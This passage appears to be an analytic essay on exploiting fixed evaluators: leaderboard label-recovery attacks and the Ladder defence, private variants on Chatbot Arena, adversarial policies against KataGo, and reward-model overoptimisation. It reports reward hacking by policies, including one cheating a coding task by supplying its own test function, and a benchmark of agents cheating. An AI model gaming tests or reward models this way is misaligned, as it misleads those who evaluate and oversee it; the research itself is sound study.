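Hardt estimated that a similar method could have lifted a contestant in the Heritage Health Prize, a $3 million Kaggle competition, from about 150th place to the top ten of the public leaderboard within 700 submissions. The estimate is rough because Hardt didn't have the real labels, so the code in *The Leaderboard Problem* draws substitutes from a simple model of how long patients stay in hospital. The code starts from two fairly good predictions instead of coin tosses and uses the leaderboard scores to find a better mixture of them.

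### What a more precise score gives away

Many competitions ask for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and score them by log loss. Log loss is the average, over the test set, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the contestant gave to the correct label, so lower is better. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, showed that a contestant can choose probabilities that make it possible to work out several labels exactly from the score.

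Whitehill's smallest example has two test items and three categories. The contestant gives the categories of the first item probabilities of 13.5, 36.8 and 49.7 per cent, and those of the second item 0.03, 1.8 and 98.1 per cent. Each combination of labels then produces a different score:

| | Second item in category 1 | Second item in category 2 | Second item in category 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First item in category 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
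| First item in category 2 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First item in category 3 | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

If the leaderboard shows 3.00, the first item must be in category 1 and the second in category 2. In a larger test set, the contestant gives every untested item equal probabilities, so those items add a known amount to the score, which the contestant can subtract.

In 2017, Whitehill used leaderboard scores to recover test labels in a Kaggle competition to choose treatments from cervical scans. The first stage had 512 test images in three categories, and the leaderboard reported the log loss on all of them. By testing up to six labels per submission, Whitehill recovered all 512 in fewer than 100 submissions, without training a classifier. This gave a score of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848, tied with several others. The final ranking included new images, which made up three-quarters of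 the test set. Whitehill gave the three categories equal probabilities for these images and fell to 225th.

Random guessing against a plain accuracy score is far slower. About 100 random guesses on 512 yes-or-no labels would bring public accuracy to only about 64 per cent.

Rounding the scores offers some protection. Whitehill simulated a harder case in which the leaderboard scored only a quarter of 2,048 items and the attacker did not know which ones. With scores to one decimal place, the attack got 38.8 per cent of the scored labels right, not much better than the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. With three decimal places it got 59.4 per cent, and with five it got 93.6 per cent.

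Kaggle also limits how often people can submit, which caps the information a contestant can extract, much as a loss limit caps what a market maker can pay out. But a sensible limit depends on how much each score reveals. The cervical-scan competition allowed five submissions a day, so Whitehill needed about 20 days to recover all the labels. At the same rate, submitting 400 random guesses would take 80 days and raise accuracy on 4,000 labels by ten percentage points.

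Submission limits also give honest contestants fewer chances to refine their models, as Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) point out in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a contestant a new score only when an entry beats that contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the margin is one percentage point and the leaderboard shows an error rate of 30 per cent, an entry at 29.3 per cent changes nothing. An entry at 28.4 per cent lowers the displayed rate to 28 per cent, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest multiple of the margin.

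A contestant who submits random guesses to the Ladder mostly gets the same score back and can't tell which guesses were slightly better than average. Timber Hill made a similar repair in Oslo, after which a very small trade no longer moved the price.

With a margin of one point, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however many entries the contestant sends. This limits how many different sequences of feedback the contestant could receive. Blum and Hardt count these sequences and show that, with enough labels, the public scores are probably close to the true scores for every entry the contestant could submit in response to any of them.

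They measure the Ladder's error by the largest gap, at any time, between the displayed score and the true score of the contestant's best entry so far. For k entries and n labels, the guarantees compare as follows, leaving out constant factors:

| | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary leaderboard under the random-guess attack | at least √(k/n) |
| Ladder, whatever the contestant does | at most (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) |
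| Best that any method could guarantee | √(log(k)/n) |

The number of entries matters much less under the Ladder because its error bound depends only on the logarithm of that number. With 4,000 labels, going from 400 random guesses to 40,000 would raise the attack's score on an ordinary leaderboard from 60 per cent to more than 99 per cent, but would raise the Ladder's error bound by only about a tenth.

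Because of the cube root, however, the guarantee requires many labels. Zheng calculates that an error of 0.1 requires roughly 1,000 labels and an error of 0.01 roughly a million. Few organisers have a million labels to spare, and Zheng suggests that those who do might gain more by adding them to the training set. The guarantee is a worst-case bound, and Zheng did not know of any attack that reaches it.

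Blum and Hardt simulated their attack with 4,000 public labels and another 8,000 for an independent check. They adapted it to the Ladder by combining only the guesses that had improved the displayed score. Few guesses do this, because each new record is harder to beat. Among 400 random guesses, only six or seven would be expected to set a record, even with no minimum margin for improvement. The ordinary leaderboard soon became badly wrong, while the Ladder's score stayed within the range expected from the luckiest single guess, which is about 52 per cent for 400 guesses.

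They also replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction competition. The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle. A few places in the top ten were swapped, but most of those ten entries were too close to separate statistically. Because little overfitting had occurred in this competition, the replay is evidence that the Ladder doesn't interfere with ordinary contestants. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the proof and the simulation.

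### Getting past the Ladder

Because an organiser may not know in advance what margin to use, Blum and Hardt ran these experiments with a version that sets it automatically, at roughly one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the old best. The margin shrinks as the two entries become more alike, and Zheng found a way to exploit this.

The contestant starts with an entry that is half yes and half no, then swaps one yes and one no in each new entry. If both answers were wrong, both become right, and accuracy rises by 2/n. The automatic margin for this change is only about 1.4/n, so the leaderboard shows the improvement. The contestant keeps the swap and tries another pair. A fixed margin of one percentage point would have hidden the improvement, since two more correct answers out of 4,000 raise accuracy by only 0.05 points.

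Even a leaderboard that shows only exact ranks can leak every label. In another of Zheng's attacks, the contestant opens two accounts and submits entries that differ by one label, and the ranks show which entry is better. The contestant then changes another label in the better entry and submits it from the lower-ranked account, which overtakes the other only if the change was right. Repeating this eventually produces a perfect entry. Rounding the scores stops the attack by leaving the two accounts tied.

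Multiple accounts also weaken the Ladder's guarantee. Zheng extended the proof to a contestant with M accounts and found that the number of labels needed for a given error grows in proportion to M. If the contestant opens a new account for every guess, no account has a previous best, so the Ladder scores every guess and the original attack works again. Competition rules usually forbid this, but Blum and Hardt also describe a stricter design that doesn't depend on contestants obeying the rules. It compares each new entry with the scores already on the leaderboard instead of with the team's own record.

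Chaibub Neto and colleagues found an attack that needs only one account but many submissions and a small test set. They simulated a competition to predict a number from 1,000 measurements, none of which was related to it. They split 120 cases about equally among training, the public leaderboard and the final ranking, so the public leaderboard used only about 40 cases.

The attacker first submits 1,000 models, each using a single measurement. The last model to improve the displayed score uses a measurement that happens to fit the public cases well. The attacker then pairs that measurement with each of the other 999, again finds the last model to improve the score, and keeps adding measurements this way. After ten rounds and almost 10,000 submissions, the model's average squared error was about 0.4 on the public leaderboard. Its expected error on the final set was about 1, no better than always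 predicting the average.

This is consistent with Blum and Hardt's theorem, which guarantees very little with 40 cases. But it matters in medicine, where a competition may depend on a clinical trial that nobody can repeat on a larger scale. Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed adding randomness to the Ladder. When an entry earns a new score, their version repeatedly samples the public cases at random, with replacement, and reports the average score over those samples. Averaging over more samples gives honest contestants a more accurate score, but also makes it easier for an attacker to spot small gains.

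### How much overfitting happens in practice

Ordinary contestants seem to do little damage, although these attacks show what a determined one could do. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The two scores mostly agreed closely. Even among the highest-scoring entries, any overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy.

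The exceptions usually had another explanation. One competition had only 90 public test cases. In another, on recordings of brain activity, the organisers divided the test data by person instead of at random, so the public and final sets differed from the start. Roelofs and colleagues attributed another exception, the competition Whitehill attacked, to the release of its test set in two stages. They suggested 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for competitions scored on accuracy.

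Blum and Hardt had offered a possible reason for such results. A contestant who tries a new model, checks whether it clearly beats the last one and ignores small differences is in effect following the Ladder's rule voluntarily. The attacks depend on collecting small differences that don't reflect how good a model is.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of a test set makes results more reliable. Their data can't answer this, because Kaggle already limited submissions and awarded prizes based on scores on a separate test set. Contestants had little to gain by exploiting the public score, and the study can't show what they would have done if that score had decided the prizes.

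### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers of AI models have more to gain from a high public score, since companies and journalists follow the rankings. The best-known ranking, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), uses visitors' votes instead of hidden labels. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of their contests. The formula is fixed, but the scores depend on human judgments, and new votes keep arriving.

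Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many unreleased variants of a model under false names and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March. Several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

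The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even if all the models are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error. That is true, but it is also why selection matters, since a developer free to publish only the higher score would benefit from that error.

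The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but one passage in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while another gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. Its own simulation of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each gave a gain of about 11 points, enough to raise a model's win rate from 50 to about 51.6 per cent.

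*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the operators' case, explains that the best variant may score highly because it was lucky with its voters or because voters really prefer it. Fresh votes after the release gradually remove the effect of luck, as does a final test set that played no part in choosing the entry. The note describes the second reason as harmless, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

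This is a good answer to the charge that luck inflates the scores, at least once enough fresh votes have come in. It is less convincing about the second effect, because the variant that wins the most votes may not be the best in other respects. Meta's entry in April 2025 is an example. On 8 April, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a statement from the Arena saying that Meta should have made clearer that its listed version of Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). More votes from the same kind of visitor would not have corrected a score that came from appealing to those visitors.

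Developers can also train on the prompts they collect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The extra data did little to improve its performance on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

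Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every private result and limit each developer to a small number of variants at once, such as three. The Arena adopted neither proposal. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, developers may still test multiple variants and receive the results privately. If a model was tested anonymously before its release, its score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer who wants a score listed before release must also confirm in writing that the public model will be identical, and the Arena removes the model if it differs. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. The rules make it harder to rank one model and release another, but a developer can still tune a model to voters' tastes and release that one.

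## A frozen Go program beaten by a policy trained against it

The market makers and leaderboards described so far follow rules short enough to write down. A neural network is also a fixed rule once its training stops, but nobody can find its mistakes by reading the millions of numbers in it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a mistake in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second network to beat it. This attacker won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo plays far better than any human, though a beginner can beat the attacker.

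### How the attacker learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a board, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves for a given position and estimates who will win. A search then tries out continuations and uses the network to judge them. Each step of the search is called a visit, and KataGo is stronger than the best humans when it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

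The attacker had gray-box access, meaning it could give KataGo's network any position and see the output, but could not see the numbers inside it. It used these outputs to predict KataGo's replies during its own search. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo, and moved on to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough. Each version stayed frozen while the attacker trained against it. The attacker learned only from playing to win, with no instruction to look for flaws.

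The first attacker won on something close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. When KataGo played without search, the attacker could get it to pass while it was predicting a win by about 135 points. KataGo then lost by about 86 points under the computer rules it was using. This attacker needed 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,600 games against the patched program. But the patch created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever plays first in a corner loses the stones there, so the right move is to pass. The patched KataGo had to play, and another attacker learned to set up such corners.

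### Groups joined in a circle

Another attacker, also trained against the patched program, found a much more serious flaw. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker gradually encloses. Even an amateur would see that KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but KataGo plays elsewhere. It often estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until a move or so before it loses the whole ring.

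This attacker also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware. In five positions from games the attacker had won, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits. The attacker also adapted to deeper search. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the fatal mistake came about eight moves before the capture, compared with about six when KataGo searched much less.

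Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing that Wang and colleagues estimated was used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later put the figure at 10 per cent in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* because they estimated that KataGo's training had used more computing. The attacker's network has about 1 million parameters, compared with KataGo's 47 million.

The attacker got these results despite being a weak Go player. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server and earned a novice's rank. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another.

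### Other programs and human players

The same attacker won 6.1 per cent of 132 games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 per cent of 142 games against a third, ELF OpenGo. In these games, its search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

People did much better once they understood how the attack worked. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that someone else was running on the online server, and won again after giving it a nine-stone head start. With that head start, a human professional would expect to beat any opponent. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

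An exploit that people can learn and repeat is more worrying than a freak sequence of moves. Someone could also develop an exploit on a program they can download, then use it against a similar program they can't inspect.

### Training on known attacks

In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's main developer, began starting about 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions containing rings. By the following May the original attacker could hardly win a game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated networks, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, though its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97 to 56 per cent. The new exploit still used rings, but KataGo's defence against the old version evidently did not generalise to the new one.

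Tseng and colleagues later found that a new ring attacker won 65 per cent of games against the KataGo network of December 2023 at 4,096 visits. A different attacker got KataGo to give away two stones as if it could take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position prohibited the recapture. A group of the attacker's stones that had looked dead then survived. This "gift" attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, even though KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that the repetition rule prohibits.

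Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen to zero and the ring attacker's to 3 per cent. KataGo was still vulnerable, but tests against only these two attackers would not have shown it. Tseng and colleagues trained an older ring attacker further against the May network, using less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, with a larger, more stretched-out ring.

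### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a copy of KataGo against the latest attacker until the copy stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the hardened copy, and repeated this for nine rounds. With a little search, each copy beat nearly all the attackers it had already faced. But the ninth attacker won 59 per cent of games against the ninth copy at 4,096 visits, and 42 per cent at 65,536.

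Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never seen the intermediate copies. These attackers won 81 and 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but only about 5 per cent at 4,096, so the nine rounds gave some protection.

Over nine rounds of defence, training the program to resist attacks took 282 days of computing on a single graphics chip, while the nine rounds spent finding new attacks for it to learn from took 5,114. All nine attackers used rings, and a person who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

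### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to ring attacks probably all used convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Such a network might judge whether a group is safe by looking at one stretch of it at a time, and so misjudge a ring. Wu had suggested something similar. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post by the researchers, suspected the same cause and thought that fixes would only move the weakness around, "like squeezing a balloon".

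To test this, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5 per cent of games when the transformer used 512 visits (search steps) per move. After further training, the attacker won 78 per cent of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, a setting at which the researchers estimated it was superhuman.

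The transformer had particular trouble with rings. In one position on a small board, Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of victory. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7 per cent. The transformer had also become more vulnerable to the original attacker as it got better at Go.

That leaves self-play as a likely cause, because a program that trains only against itself may rarely encounter a large ring under attack. The experiment does not prove this, and Tseng and colleagues say that a much deeper transformer might do better.

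The table shows how well the new attackers did against each defence. The last column compares the total compute used to train each attacker, including the compute for any earlier attacker it started from, with the compute used to train the defender.

| Defence | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known attacks, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
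| Known attacks, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Known attacks, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer had little training by KataGo's standards. The extra training against it took about three-quarters as much compute as training the transformer.

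The researchers also had to stop an attacker from exploiting their scoring. Training games ended after 900 moves, and the software scored the board as it stood. Before the gift attacker discovered the gift, it learned to prolong games to this limit, where it might be ahead in a game it would have lost if play had continued. Counting these games as losses reduced their share from 59 to 22 per cent. They disappeared only when the penalty was worse than that for the heaviest possible defeat.

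### Since 2024

No published Go program seems to have withstood a new attacker trained against it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. According to Tseng and colleagues, it handled ring positions better than a purely convolutional network but was still vulnerable. KataGo now supports transformers, but the earlier experiment gives little reason to expect that change alone to remove the weakness. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still listed vulnerability to these attacks among KataGo's imperfections.

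Researchers still use frozen KataGo networks as opponents. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat, has them try to beat such a network from a favourable position in at most eight moves. The network has the same design as the two that Tseng and colleagues beat in 2024. Eight moves leave little room to build and surround a ring, and the benchmark was not meant to measure KataGo's resistance to this attack.

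More of the recent work on repeated attack and defence concerns language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model together. After this training, the success rate of one standard method of getting a model to answer harmful requests fell from 45 to 7 per cent, and that of another fell from 62 to 25 per cent. In *GPT-Red* (2026), defenders became steadily better at resisting attacks kept out of training, but some attackers settled on a narrow range of strategies. This limits the defender, which can't learn from attacks it hasn't faced. Tseng and colleagues had the same difficulty with ring attacks.

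These results are better than those of the Go defences, but the tests differ. Held-out attacks show whether a defence works beyond its training examples. The Go programs failed a harder test, in which a new attacker trained for a long time against the finished defender.

### Testing an evaluator

A policy in training exploits a frozen reward model roughly as the attacker exploited KataGo. KataGo's excellent record came from games in which large rings hardly ever appeared. Similarly, an evaluator's accuracy on a sample of ordinary answers shows how often it is right about answers like those, but is little evidence of how accurately it will judge the unusual answers that training may produce.

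Correcting the evaluator's known mistakes is still worthwhile, since it makes some attacks harder. But if a developer adds last month's exploits to a reward model's training data and then checks that they no longer score well, the check covers only the old attacks. A stricter test is to train a new policy against the corrected model and have people judge its highest-scoring answers. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes the same pattern across machine learning, where defences against one kind of attack typically give little protection against others.

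The comparison with Go may exaggerate the danger for evaluators because the attackers could play as strangely as they liked, whereas developers often use a KL penalty to keep a policy close to where it started. KataGo stayed frozen while each attacker learned. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender during the attack, much as some developers update a reward model during training.

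## Reward models held fixed during training

Developers often train a reward model, freeze it, and then optimise a policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the policy is optimised for so long that its answers get worse while their scores keep rising.

### Two ways to optimise against a frozen model

The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, doesn't change the policy. It generates n answers to a question, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. The kept answers still differ from the policy's ordinary answers, by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. For the best of 10, this is 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and each further tenfold increase in n adds roughly 2.3 nats.

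Reinforcement learning changes the policy, usually to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. Training that fully maximised this objective would multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescale the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.5 and one answer scores one point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's would become about 7.4 times as large. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting policy.

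### A large model in place of human judges

Researchers need to measure the true quality of a model's answers at every stage to see when they start getting worse, but human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true objective. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

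The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the gain in the gold score:

| Method | Gain | Peak | Gain gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(a − b d) | d = a/(2b) | d = a/b |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b ln d) | d = e^(a/b − 1) | d = e^(a/b) |

The number a mostly reflects how fast quality improves at first, and b how fast the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. Both depend on the method and the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n sampling would give these results:

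| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Ten samples give most of the benefit, while sampling 24 million answers would do no better on average than sampling one. Halving b would double the best possible gain, but reaching it would take 24 million samples.

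Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. It still fitted when they tested it with up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after seeing all the results. The reinforcement-learning formula has a known flaw, an infinite slope at the start, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

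### Why quality falls

Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will then be, in expectation, 1 point above average in quality. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but choosing a higher-scoring answer still raises expected quality.

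Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may score longer answers higher, and the policy will keep making its answers longer after the extra length has stopped improving them. Larger proxies and more training data made the fall smaller. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

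A policy with 6 billion parameters didn't overoptimise sooner than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy gained less because it was better to begin with. Gao and colleagues warn that this pattern might not hold for a system capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

Scores on individual questions changed much less smoothly than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model's scores were evidently imperfect too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from a larger model, but not how far that larger model departs from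 what people want.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

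Their theory treats optimisation as a selection problem. Each possible answer has a quality drawn independently from the same normal distribution, and the developer knows only the results of M comparisons, which involve at most 2M answers. The best of m such draws is on average at most √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, so the data can't support a larger gain than this, however cleverly the developer uses them. The KL budget sets a separate limit of √(2K) standard deviations, even for someone who knows the quality of every answer. Together these give

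gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain within a constant factor of this limit.

Suppose p is 1 per cent. With 3,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 2.87 standard deviations, and a KL budget above 4.1 nats doesn't raise that limit. With 300,000, the limit is 4.17 standard deviations and the useful budget is 8.7 nats. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by only 45 per cent. Although p is hard to know in practice, the formula still suggests increasing the KL budget by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data.

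To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among n answers to each of 128 new questions, with n as high as 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any value of n.

The square root of ln M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks when the proxies learned from clean labels. When the researchers added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, it explained about 95 to 96 per cent. The fit is good, but each curve has two adjustable parameters and only ten data points, and ln M itself did almost as well. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, ln M explained 99.0 per cent of the variation and its square root 99.2 per cent. Statistical tests favoured the square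 root for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M, which explained only about half the variation.

### Where the two accounts differ

The two accounts agree about the start of the curve, because a gain proportional to √K is proportional to d, but they differ about what happens with too much optimisation. In the 2022 formulas, the gold score peaks and then falls until the whole gain is lost. The limit in the 2026 law never falls, and it stays flat once K exceeds the logarithm of the data.

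This is partly because the proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons. Optimising harder against such a proxy never lowers expected quality. A real network also makes mistakes about answers that its training data cover poorly, and Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to mistakes like these.

The 2026 experiments use real networks, but they record only the peak gold score for each proxy and omit what happened afterward. Aouad and colleagues needed the gold scores to find that peak. A developer who has only the proxy can't tell from its scores when to stop, so the law describes what is achievable if training stops at the right time.

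Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. Their second method was an idealised version of it that reweighted the same 8,192 sampled answers, so neither method could reach answers that the starting policy would almost never give. For now, the 2022 curves are the better guide to how a long training run can fail, while the 2026 law is more useful for estimating how much more preference data would help.

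### KL budgets in practice

The right KL budget depends on the optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, so a budget of 4 nats that is right for best-of-n could be much too small for reinforcement learning.

Their KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score, and its effect was like stopping training early. So they set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning runs, though they caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

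More recent experiments suggest why a penalty can have so little influence early in training. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a penalty coefficient, β, of 0.005 and rewards measured in standard deviations. At the theoretical optimum, scoring a tenth of a standard deviation more than another answer would multiply an answer's odds over it by about 485 million, but training never got that far. When they changed the reward model, the policy's initial response did not depend on β, and the response levelled off at about half of what the theory predicts. In a short run, the learning rate and the number of steps may therefore limit the policy more than the penalty does.

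A much stronger KL penalty can stop both the hacking and most of the learning. In a programming task in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the policy could pass by supplying its own test function, and without a penalty it cheated in up to 49.8 per cent of cases. Raising the penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. Removing the penalty is also risky, because optimisation without any constraint often produces incoherent text (*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, 2026).

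Developers use sampled answers to estimate the KL divergence for the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that an estimate that is right on average can still push the policy in the wrong direction, depending on where the training code uses it. Set-ups that avoided this problem produced better models.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

Limiting how far a policy moves with a KL budget may not limit how much undeserved reward the policy collects. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the budget does not limit this reward when the reward model's errors have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

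Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a meaningless answer a score of 1,000, and the starting policy produces that answer once in a billion times. A policy that produces it once in a hundred times raises the average score by 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting policy. Now suppose another meaningless answer scores 100,000 and has a starting probability of one in 10¹⁵, so that the probability falls with the cube of the score. Producing that answer once in 10,000 times also raises the average by 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.0024 nats. If this pattern continues, even rarer answers with higher scores allow the same gain with arbitrarily little KL divergence, while at least 99.99 per cent of the policy's answers are as good or bad as before.

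This doesn't work if errors have light tails. If the starting probability of an answer that scores t falls as e^(−t), the same increase of 10 requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, regardless of t. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the optimal policy grows without bound as the penalty shrinks.

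A fixed cap on KL divergence could be especially vulnerable to reward hacking. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it cheats and how large a reward-model error it exploits. Good ordinary answers use up some of the divergence the cap allows. Once cheating brings in a very large reward, the policy gets more reward by using that divergence to cheat instead. They argue informally that true quality would probably end up near its starting level.

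The reward models they tested did not seem to have this problem. They scored tens of thousands of texts with two open models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. Using the best example 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. A better search might find worse errors, and later reward models could differ.

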